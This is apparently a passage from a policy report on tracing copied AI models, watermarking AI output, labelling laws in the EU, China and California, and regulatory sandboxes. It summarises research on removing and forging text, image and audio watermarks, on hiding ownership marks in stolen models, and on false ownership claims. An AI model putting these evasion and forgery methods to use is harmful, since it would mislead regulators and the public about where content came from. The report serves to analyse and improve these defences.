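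A copied model would keep these leftover values, so they could also help to identify its source. But two developers who used the same chips, software and starting number might share some of them by coincidence. Even the evidence about which hardware was used is limited. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the researchers say the traces support "without proving" the idea that Blackwell chips did the rest of the training.

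Other fingerprints come from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while computing an answer. An investigator gives the original model and the suspected copy the same text and checks whether their activations follow a similar pattern. This requires access to the activations of both models.

The least demanding methods use only the model's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses ten questions, each asked 20 times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The test set contained 149 models derived from seven base models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions. The largest had 14 billion parameters, making it much smaller than today's leading models. Some other answer-based methods can only choose from a fixed list of known models, so they can't identify a source that isn't on the list.

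| Test | Access to the suspected copy | Preparation before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the weights | Its weights | Train the mark into the model |
| Secret questions | Queries only | Train the answers into the model |
| Fingerprint in the weights | Its weights, and the original's | None |
| Fingerprint in the activations | Ability to run both models and see inside them | None |
| Fingerprint in the answers | Queries only, though some methods need the original's weights | None |

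### How many matches are enough?

Suppose a developer asks a suspected copy ten secret questions, and an unrelated model would give each prearranged answer 1% of the time. If the answers are independent, the probability of eight or more matches by chance is:

45 × 0.01<sup>8</sup> × 0.99<sup>2</sup> + 10 × 0.01<sup>9</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>10</sup> ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup>

The 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight questions match, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose which nine match. The probability of so many matches by chance is about 4 in 10<sup>15</sup>, so coincidence is not a believable explanation.

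But requiring eight matches would miss many real copies. If fine-tuning has erased 40% of the marks, a copy will match on six questions on average and reach eight only 17% of the time. Requiring four matches would catch 95% of these copies, but it would also flag about two unrelated models in a million. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, so a developer that tested them all might wrongly flag about four.

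The developer could solve this by asking more questions. If it asked 20 and required at least eight matches, the test would catch 98% of copies and flag about one unrelated model in 90 billion.

All of this depends on the 1% figure. In Nasery and Hayase's experiments, the unmarked model had on average a 1.4% chance of giving the chosen answer. But their program picks each answer from only three candidates, so their mathematical guarantee allows for an unrelated model that matches a third of the time. In that case, eight or more matches out of ten would happen by chance in about 0.3% of tests. It is also doubtful that the matches are independent, since two models trained on the same websites may share unusual answers. A developer should therefore try the questions on many unrelated models before accusing anyone.

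### Rival claims

Even a perfect score doesn't prove ownership, because a dishonest rival can make up a mark afterwards. To fake a mark in the weights, the rival could take any published model, generate random rows of numbers and reverse the signs of the rows that give the wrong bit. The model would then appear to contain whatever string the rival wanted. To fake secret questions, the rival could ask a model odd questions, write down the answers and claim to have planted them.

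The owner therefore has to show that the secret existed before the dispute. Adi and colleagues proposed using a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. In practice, it might work like this:

1. Before releasing the model, the developer combines its list of questions and answers with a long random number and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered the list.
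2. A neutral registrar stores the hash and the date. The hash doesn't reveal the questions.
3. In a dispute, the developer gives the registrar the list and the random number, and the registrar checks that they produce the same hash.
4. The registrar sends the questions to the suspected copy and counts the matches.

The registrar has to be trustworthy, because anyone who learns the questions can retrain a copy to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues thought a judge could act as registrar, and suggested storing the hash on a public, time-stamped record such as a blockchain.

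A thief might also add a second mark to the stolen copy and register that mark. The copy would then contain both marks, but the developer's original would contain only the first, which would have the earlier registration date.

However, registration doesn't stop a rival from preparing a false claim in advance. Some inputs produce the same wrong answer from many independently trained models. A dishonest developer could find such inputs, register them as its secret questions and wait for a competitor to release a model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) reports that false claims of this kind succeeded against every scheme of the general type it studied, including in a test on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar success against three fingerprinting methods.

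The registrar could make this much harder by choosing random answers itself and requiring the developer to train them into the model. It could also try the questions on several unrelated models during a dispute. If those models gave the same answers, the claim would fail.

### What the marks survive

A useful mark has to survive the changes people make to models for ordinary reasons. Besides fine-tuning models, people merge them by combining their weights, prune them by removing weights, and quantise them by storing each weight less precisely to save memory. Tests of whether marks survive these changes have become thorough. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), for example, merges marked models with others in nine proportions, from 10% to 90%, using four methods, and quantises them to 8 bits and 4 bits per weight.

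Marks survive fine-tuning fairly well. When Nasery and Hayase's team put 8,192 marks in Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions, more than 60% of the marks survived. With 1,024 marks, 77% survived. The team could raise this to 97% by dropping the safeguards that protected the model's general performance, but the model's average benchmark score then fell from 61.1 to 58.0. A developer with plenty of marks would probably accept losing some rather than sell a worse model.

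*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tries to make marking easier by generating the changes to a model's weights from a written prompt. This could suit a developer that needs a different mark for each customer. The marks survived quantisation, and in most of the models tested they also survived fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

The best reported result is from *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which describes PROSE, a method that links the mark to the meaning of the model's answers in a chosen subject. PROSE recognised three marked models under all 19 conditions tested for each, and didn't wrongly identify any of the three unmarked models. But three unmarked models are far too few to measure the false positive rate. Even if that rate were 60%, PROSE would have a 6% chance of getting all three right.

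### Hosts that hide the mark

Most of these tests involve changes that an honest user might make. Nasery and Contente's team instead asked what would happen if the company running a stolen model tried to hide its origin. They assumed that the company had the weights and knew how the marking method worked but didn't know the secret questions, and that the model's owner could only send it queries.

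They defeated all ten methods they tried. All of the owner's queries failed with eight of the methods, and 94% and 65% failed with the other two. The stolen models remained useful to ordinary customers. The eight included *Instructional Fingerprinting* and the method that Nasery and Hayase had used to insert 24,576 marks, so more marks do not help if a host can suppress them all. The method with a 65% failure rate might still work if the owner could send enough queries.

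This is the strongest evidence against relying on secret questions in a dispute with a determined thief. Such questions could still catch careless copying, and many people who break a licence may not bother to hide it. The attacks also worked by interfering with the inputs and outputs of the host's service. An investigator who obtained the weights by court order and ran them on a separate machine would probably still find the marks, provided the host had handed over the right file.

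PROSE is newer, and its developers tested it against some deliberate attacks. But because these were the developers' own tests, a regulator would want outside researchers to attack it too.

### Models trained on another model's answers

A competitor can imitate a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on answers from an existing one (the teacher). AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

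A mark that relies on secret questions usually doesn't pass from a teacher model to a student distilled from it, because the student learns from the teacher's answers to ordinary questions and nobody distilling the model would happen to ask the secret ones. *The Shape of Ownership* tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and five earlier methods failed every time.

PROSE did better because its mark affects answers throughout a subject, which in this test was school-level maths problems. The student could inherit the mark if even a small part of its training data was about that subject. The result is promising but comes from one small model. A company that distilled several teachers at once, or avoided the marked subject, might get a much weaker mark. Developers can also put an output watermark in all of a model's text.

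### Which model is behind a service?

A mark that survives fine-tuning and quantisation is ideal for finding stolen copies, but a regulator can't use it to confirm that a company is still running the exact version that was approved. The mark might still be there even if the company had fine-tuned the model to ignore safety instructions.

*KBF* (2026) describes a test that is sensitive to small changes. The test asks a service factual questions chosen around the limits of a model's knowledge, then compares the answers with those from a reference version. The paper uses it to audit companies that resell access to other firms' models. In the paper, a failure means only that the service's answers were inconsistent with the reference under the conditions tested, since the cause could be a different model, a changed setting or an update.

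A regulator could use such a test to decide when to ask questions. To prove which model is running, it would need stronger evidence, such as a signed statement from confidential computing hardware.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were "finding watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to build Kimi K3.

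In his reported remarks, Bessent didn't explain what the watermarks were or how officials had detected them. He may not have meant marks that a developer deliberately inserted. Kimi K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported a statistical analysis of how often this happened.

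A model's name for itself is weak evidence of distillation, because the internet is full of conversations with Claude from which a model could pick up the name. Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim, who studied the behaviour in Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, said it was "not proof of a distillation", according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. Kimi K3 stopped calling itself Claude unprompted after 20 July, possibly because Moonshot had changed something. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reported that some experts doubted the accusation because Fable had come out so shortly before Kimi K3 that it was unlikely to be the main source of Kimi K3's abilities.

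Anthropic based its own public case on account records. In February 2026 it accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September the FBI and two other US agencies said Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, as The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reported. China's government rejects the accusations.

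Account records can show that somebody collected the answers, but not that a particular model learned from them. An inherited mark could show that it did, and the two kinds of evidence would be much stronger together.

Proof of distillation wouldn't settle whether anyone had broken the law. CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* reports that it is hard to say when distillation becomes theft of intellectual property. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that the US should punish large-scale fraud, such as the use of fake accounts, instead of banning distillation, because every AI company uses it and a ban would be unenforceable.

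Bessent has threatened sanctions and trade restrictions against Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. If the government wants to use watermarks to justify such penalties, it should let independent experts repeat the watermark test on the accused model and on unrelated models. Kimi K3 would be a good first case because Moonshot promised to publish its weights, so the experts could run the model themselves.

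## How can AI outputs be marked, and do the marks survive?

To comply with labelling laws, developers can put output watermarks in the text, pictures, sound and video their models generate, or attach a signed record, called provenance metadata, to the file.

### Favouring some words over others

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually has at least 50,000 to choose from. At each step the model gives every token a probability, and the software running the model picks one at random in line with those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hid a signal in these choices:

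1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list, which might contain a quarter of all tokens, and a "red" list.
3. It raises the scores of the green tokens, then picks the next token in the usual way.
4. It makes a new green list for the next token, and so on to the end of the text.

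The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recomputes the green list for each position and counts the green tokens.

In one setting, the boost made each green token about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If two words were equally likely and only one was green, the software would choose the green one 88% of the time instead of 50%. But after "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a 99% probability. Even if "Obama" was red and every alternative green, the software would still choose it 93% of the time. The method therefore has most effect where several words would do equally well, and readers are unlikely to notice it there.

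To decide whether a text has the mark, the detector calculates a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, of which 90 are green, and each green list contains a quarter of the vocabulary. Chance would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. If somebody rewrites half the passage without the mark, the 100 remaining original tokens include about 45 green ones, and the 100 new tokens include about 25 by chance. The green count falls to about 70 and z to about 3.3.

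Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which the rewritten passage would not reach. By their calculation, about 30 human texts in a million would pass this threshold by chance. That figure assumes chance variation follows a bell curve. An exact calculation for 200 tokens and lists of this size gives about 60 in a million. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch around 60% of passages rewritten like this one, but would also flag well over 1,000 human texts in a million. That error rate might be acceptable for a social network that adds a small label, but not for a university that expels students.

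Longer texts make the choice easier. If the passage had 400 tokens and somebody rewrote half of it, z would still be about 4.6.

To test the method, the researchers used OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, to generate about 500 news-style texts of 200 tokens each, this time with half the vocabulary on each green list. The detector found the mark in 98.4% of them, including all of the three-quarters where the model had the most choice of words. In the texts it missed, the model typically had little choice, often because it was reproducing something memorised from its training data. Computer code causes the same difficulty, since the first few characters of a line often determine the rest.

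Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", the detector will count 50 green tokens in a human-written article that repeats the name 50 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues solve this by counting each repeated pair only once.

A developer can also base each list on several preceding tokens, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes. This makes it harder for outsiders to work out the lists, but makes the mark more fragile. Suppose an editor changes one token in ten at random. If each list depends on one preceding token, about 81% of positions will keep both their original token and their original list. If each list depends on four, only 59% will.

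### Google's tournament

Google DeepMind uses a different method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. When the company published the details in *Nature* in October 2024, it believed this was the first large-scale use of a watermark in generated text, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Instead of boosting a list of words, the software holds a knockout tournament for each token:

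1. It draws a group of candidate tokens using the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
2. A secret key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a random-looking 0 or 1.
3. The candidates compete in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and the software settles ties at random.
4. The winners get new numbers and compete again, until one token is left.

The detector computes the same numbers for a finished text and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for marked text.

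In a tournament with one round and two candidates, the signal comes from the cases where the candidates differ. If two words are equally likely, both candidates are the same word half the time, and the tournament changes nothing. The other half of the time they differ, and in three cases out of four the winner has a 1. This raises the average from 0.5 to 0.625. If one word has a 99% probability, the average rises only to 0.505, so SynthID-Text also has trouble with predictable text.

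One advantage of this kind of tournament over green lists is that, over many different keys, words come up exactly as often as they would without the mark, because each word is equally likely to get a 1. A green list gives unlikely words a higher chance than the model would. Nature Asia calls the version that preserves these probabilities "non-distortionary". A second version makes the mark easier to detect but slightly lowers the quality of the text.

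Google tested the non-distortionary version on real users by comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the mark and some without. It found no sign that the mark made responses worse. Nature Asia reports that the mark had a negligible effect on the amount of computing needed.

This is good evidence that marking text is practical for a company. It is much weaker evidence that the marks last, because the users were rating answers, not trying to remove the marks. Google DeepMind says the method can work on as few as three sentences, but it is weaker on edited text, according to The Decoder. Omidi, Dong and Wang later proved, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, that the detector's simple average becomes unreliable when a tournament has more rounds, and they report an attack that "completely" breaks the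 system. SynthID-Text can also use detection scores that weight some rounds more than others, so the result may not apply equally to every version.

### Marks in pictures and sound

Pictures have much more room for a mark than text does. A black-and-white photograph might have a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The software could use a secret key to assign +1 or −1 to every pixel and adjust its brightness by that amount, a change too small to see.

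To find the mark, the detector subtracts the photograph's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and adds up the products. In an unmarked photograph, the positive and negative numbers mostly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the total will usually be within about 50,000 of zero. The mark adds 1,000,000 to the total, which gives a z score of 20, compared with 6.5 for the 200-token passage. Cropping the picture to a tenth of its size would still leave a score of about 6.3, provided the detector could line up the pattern.

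A watermark's pattern is difficult to line up with a picture that somebody has rotated, resized or compressed. Developers therefore often train two neural networks together, one to insert the mark and one to find it, and distort the pictures between those two steps. The networks learn to use patterns that survive those distortions, but the patterns may not survive a distortion that the developer left out of the training.

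Software marks audio in much the same way, but makes its changes where louder sounds will hide them. A video can repeat the mark in many frames, so the detector may still find it in a short clip. Google uses the name SynthID for its marks in images, audio and video as well as text, although the methods differ.

### A signed record in the file

Provenance metadata doesn't alter the picture or sound at all. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and users see it under the name Content Credentials. A program that follows the standard does roughly this:

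1. It writes a record of what made the file, when, and what edits followed.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, which will reveal any later change.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key, and stores them in the file.
4. Anyone who opens the file can check the signature and calculate the hash again.

A signed record gives a much clearer result than a watermark. The signature is either valid or invalid, with no z score to interpret, and the record can include which model made the picture and the minute it did so. Forging the record would require stealing a signing key or persuading a trusted company to sign something false.

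The record is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the record, and many websites strip metadata from uploaded files. Plain text copied from a chatbot has nowhere to store a record. A missing record therefore proves nothing about where a file came from, and a valid one shows only who signed the file, not whether the scene in it happened.

Developers can combine the two methods by hiding a short identifier in the picture as a watermark and keeping the full record in an online register. If the metadata disappears, the identifier can still lead to the record.

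### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, if certain assumptions hold, an attacker with realistic computing power can erase any watermark without significantly damaging the content, even without knowing the secret key.

The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed version is as good as the original, and to make small random changes that often preserve its quality. The proof also assumes that a long series of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other. If so, an attacker who starts from a marked essay and rejects every change that makes it worse will end up with something close to a random good essay on the same subject.

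A low false positive rate protects honest writers from false accusations, but it also makes the mark removable, because the detector can flag only a small share of all good essays. If it flags 1 in 30,000, the attacker's final essay has roughly that chance of being flagged, so the mark is almost certainly gone.

How much this matters depends on the assumptions. Checking an essay is usually easier than writing one, so an attacker may be able to check changes with a weaker model than the one that wrote the essay. But an attacker who can't tell a correct medical summary from a subtly wrong one can't safely accept changes. The argument is also weaker for a legal contract or a mathematical proof, where most small changes cause errors, though such texts also leave little room for a mark. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

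They also carried out the attack. It removed the marks left by three schemes for language models, including that of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and by schemes for models that handle images, with only minor loss of quality. Watermarks can still be useful, because many people who share AI-generated content have no reason to remove them.

Cryptographers have proved that watermarks can meet more modest goals. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed one that nobody without the key can distinguish from ordinary output, assuming standard cryptography is secure, so the mark can't reduce quality in any way users could detect. It also almost never flags text that somebody wrote without the key. Christ and Gunn later designed a version that survives when someone randomly replaces or deletes a fixed share of the tokens. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because paraphrasing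 isn't random.

Another design, by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, hides a digital signature in the text, so anyone can check the mark but only the developer can create it. The check works only if the text still includes an unedited stretch long enough to hold the signature.

### Tests of removal and forgery

Small edits do not remove a mark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a strict version of their method, which uses only green tokens, and an attacker who knows every list. If the attacker changed 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way, z would still be about 6.3. Removing the mark would generally require changing about a quarter of the text.

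Rewriting does more damage. *On the Reliability of Watermarks* found that after people paraphrased marked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens (roughly 600 words) on average to recognise it, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The detector might therefore recognise the mark in a long essay but not in a product review.

Marks in images and audio can also be removed. In Erasing the Invisible, a 2024 contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the marks with little visible damage to the pictures. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of attack, and none withstood them all. Developers may have improved their marks since, but these results are a reason to doubt any claim that a mark is permanent unless outsiders have tested it.

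Marks can also be forged. Somebody could put a company's mark on hateful text to make it look as if the company's chatbot wrote it, or put an AI mark on a genuine photograph of a crime so that people dismiss it. Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed in 2024 that an attacker could learn enough about several text watermarks, just by querying the marked model, to imitate or remove them. The attack cost less than $50 and worked more than 80% of the time on average.

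A forger may not even need to learn the mark. They could instead alter text that already carries it, which becomes easier the better the mark survives editing. In the 200-token passage with a z score of 6.5, changing one word could reverse the meaning of a sentence about medicine doses, but the score would stay above 6. The detector would correctly report that the company's model had produced most of the text, and readers might blame the company for the altered dose.

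Signed metadata is much stronger evidence of origin than a watermark, because any change to the content breaks its match with the signed hash. A regulator or court should therefore treat a watermark as a lead on where content came from, and look for a signed record or the developer's own logs before blaming anyone.

### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because anyone can run them without the software that adds the mark. The methods of Kirchenbauer and Google both depend on such software, as does most marking of AI-generated pictures, so anyone who leaves it out can produce text or pictures that never had a watermark.

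Google has published SynthID-Text so that other developers can use it. This helps those who want to comply, but it doesn't bind anyone else.

A developer could instead train the model so that its weights produce marked content. Removing the mark would then take further training rather than a software change. But ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the mark even when nobody means to remove it. Someone who wants to avoid the mark can also use an older model that never had one, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

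Under California's rules, if a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The developer doesn't have to monitor licensees, though, and somebody who downloads the weights anonymously isn't identifiable.

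Websites that distribute models may be a more practical place to enforce the rules. From 2027, a Californian law will bar them from knowingly offering a generative system that does not include the required disclosures (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025). That should make unmarked models harder to find, but it won't affect copies on private computers or sites outside California's reach.

### The EU's rules

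Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text those systems produce. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that went on sale from that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

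Companies that use AI professionally have a separate duty to put visible labels on deepfakes, and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest unless someone has properly reviewed it. Hamit (2026) explains in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that correcting the spelling doesn't count as a review.

The law doesn't say which technology to use. In June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code that fills in the details (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). It calls for both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. CEPIC, a picture-industry body, reports that fingerprinting or logging, where the provider keeps a register of what its system has produced, is optional. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry,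 says that only C2PA meets its criteria.

The Code requires a watermark only on text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. This limit is sensible, given that Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of texts of that length, but most social media posts and many fake reviews will have no mark. William Fry points out that the AI Act itself has no exception for short texts, so a company that hasn't signed the Code may have to justify leaving them unmarked.

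The Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Garina (2026) cautions in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that signing doesn't guarantee compliance, because the authorities still decide whether a company has met the law. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office covers systems from companies that also made the underlying model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Those systems probably include the best-known chatbots.

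### China's and California's rules

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add visible or audible labels to content that could confuse the public. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

China also requires platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If the label is missing but the user declares the content AI-generated, or the platform detects signs of AI, the platform must describe it as possibly or suspected AI-generated. The measures forbid people to maliciously remove, alter or forge labels. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's duties and keep a log for at least six months.

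California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It first covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but since 30 September an amendment, SB 1000, has extended it to any generative system that is publicly accessible in California, apart from a few exempt categories. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads it. Mondaq's *From Disclosure To Detection* notes that the Act leaves out text and takes this as an implicit admission that text marks are still immature.

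The hidden disclosure must state the provider, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. The tests suggest that few marks would meet that standard without the feasibility qualification. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, said that some methods couldn't yet withstand attacks or even ordinary file compression, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). Courts or regulators will have to decide what "technically feasible" means.

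| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 |
| Content with hidden marks | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
| Hidden mark | Any effective method; the Code uses signed metadata and watermarks | Metadata, with watermarks encouraged | Disclosure that is very hard to remove, where feasible |
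| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | Content that could confuse the public | No longer required from AI providers |
| Public checking tool | Part of the Code | Platforms check uploads | Free tool required from each provider |

### Who complies?

Most public measurements of marking predate the EU and Californian deadlines. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marks. Most of the companies behind them had no legal duty to mark anything at the time, so the figure is a baseline for measuring compliance.

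Platforms had also often failed to pass this information on to users. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on major platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in the video's description. In both tests, the marks may have been intact when the files left the generator.

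Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, according to Hamit, but calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of AI-generated videos it missed. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the EU's Code by the end of July 2026. A useful audit would generate content with each signatory's system, make ordinary changes such as cropping and compression, and publish how often the marks survived.

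Until marking is nearly universal, people should be careful about trusting unlabelled content. Suppose AI generated 300 of the 1,000 pictures in a news feed, 60% of those were marked, and 80% of the marks survived. The platform would label 144 pictures, and 156 of the 856 unlabelled ones, nearly one in five, would be AI-generated. Becker raised this concern about visible labels, which can make people assume that everything without one is authentic. SB 1000 removed the duty to offer users a visible label.

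### Who can read the marks?

The free tools California requires should let anyone check a picture, but each tool only has to recognise content from its own provider. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin might have to try dozens of them, and even then could not rule out that an unmarked system made it. Google offers public tools for checking images, video and audio, but has been much less clear about how outsiders can check text. It describes the text mark as a feature of the Gemini app and website, and doesn't clearly say whether the text it supplies to other companies' products is marked.

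Signed metadata is easier to share, because anyone with software that follows the C2PA standard can read it. The second draft of the EU's Code would have required audio, images and video to carry a watermark that the public could read. The final version made this one of several options, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Security is one argument for that change. A public detector lets an attacker keep altering a picture until the mark disappears, and a detector that contains the secret key could help people forge the mark. Companies can reduce the risk by running the detector on their own servers and limiting how often each person can use it. California allows reasonable limits to prevent misuse. A regulator or newsroom that checks thousands of files would probably need special access.

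Companies have started working on ways to read one another's marks. Clubic's *IA générative* (2026) reports that Google says it is working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI to spread a common watermarking system. If all six used the same secret key, a single leak would let forgers imitate all of their marks. Separate keys would be safer, but a detector would have to try each key on every file. If each key produced 30 false alarms per million files, six keys would produce about 180. To reduce that number, the companies would have to set a stricter threshold, which would miss more marked content that had been edited.

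## What do regulatory sandboxes for AI do, and what have they shown?

Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, began in finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) admitted firms to the first one in 2016, and more than 50 countries have since copied the idea for finance, according to *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024).

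Some AI sandboxes supervise tests with all the usual rules in force and help firms follow them, as in the EU and at the UK's medicines regulator. Others, such as those in Utah and Texas, suspend or relax particular rules during the test.

### A note-taking assistant in the AI Airlock

TORTUS is an AI product that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. Software that influences diagnosis or treatment faces stricter rules in the UK than software that only takes notes, and it isn't always clear when a note-taking product has crossed that line. The firm that makes TORTUS explored this question in the AI Airlock, a sandbox run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The process, as described in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), went like this:

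1. Firms had three weeks in June and July 2025 to apply. MHRA received 51 applications, interviewed a shortlist and chose seven products.
2. The firms joined in October. Over the next three months, each worked with MHRA's staff to choose the questions and write a test plan.
3. From December or January, the maker of TORTUS tested its safety features in a controlled virtual setting, then in a "shadow" version of the live system that had no effect on patients' care.
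4. In February 2026, regulators, clinicians, patient representatives and technical experts discussed the product at a workshop.
5. The firm finished its analysis in April or May and wrote a case study.

About 39% of the notes in the shadow test contained something outside the product's stated purpose, compared with 20% when its guardrails (software that restricts what the model can produce) were switched on. One guardrail, designed to stop users from manipulating the model, had worked well in the virtual tests but made no significant difference in the shadow test, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. Other guardrails presumably accounted for most of the improvement.

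This shows regulators that a disclaimer about a product's purpose does not keep a language model within that purpose. But the test didn't measure whether the notes helped or harmed patients. The MHRA uses "real-world testing" to mean tests on past or synthetic data, not clinical trials.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* says that its findings are not MHRA policy, and that MHRA helped to plan the tests but the firms ran them and analysed the results themselves. A firm that leaves the Airlock still has to meet all the normal requirements for a medical device, but it will probably have a better idea of what evidence to collect.

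### What the EU's AI Act offers

An exit report helps a firm more in the EU, where the regulator writes it. Under the amended law, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authority must describe what the firm did in the sandbox and what both sides learned. Market regulators and notified bodies (independent organisations that certify products) must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent, but they can still reject the product. The public can read the report only if both the firm and the authority agree.

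Before testing starts, the firm and the authority agree on a plan. The authority then guides and supervises the work, and can suspend a test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce. Authorities should answer applicants within three months, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*.

The main legal benefit is protection from fines. If a firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority can fine it for breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the test and gave guidance.

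A firm testing AI in a sandbox remains liable for any damage it causes. Suppose its chest X-ray software misses a tumour during a hospital test. If the firm had followed the sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance, the regulator couldn't fine it under the AI Act, but the patient could still sue.

Article 59 lets firms in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The firm must be developing AI for a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease, protecting the environment or making transport safer. It must also show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be good enough. It has to keep the data in a separate, protected environment, delete it afterwards, and not use it to make decisions about the people it describes. Permission to reuse data could matter more than protection from fines to a start-up that has no other legal way to train its medical model on old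 hospital records.

Article 60 covers tests in real conditions outside a sandbox. The firm sends a test plan to the national authority and usually needs the informed consent of the people involved. A test can last six months and be extended once for another six. People must be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. This route was originally open only to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment. In the 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, the European Union extended it to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

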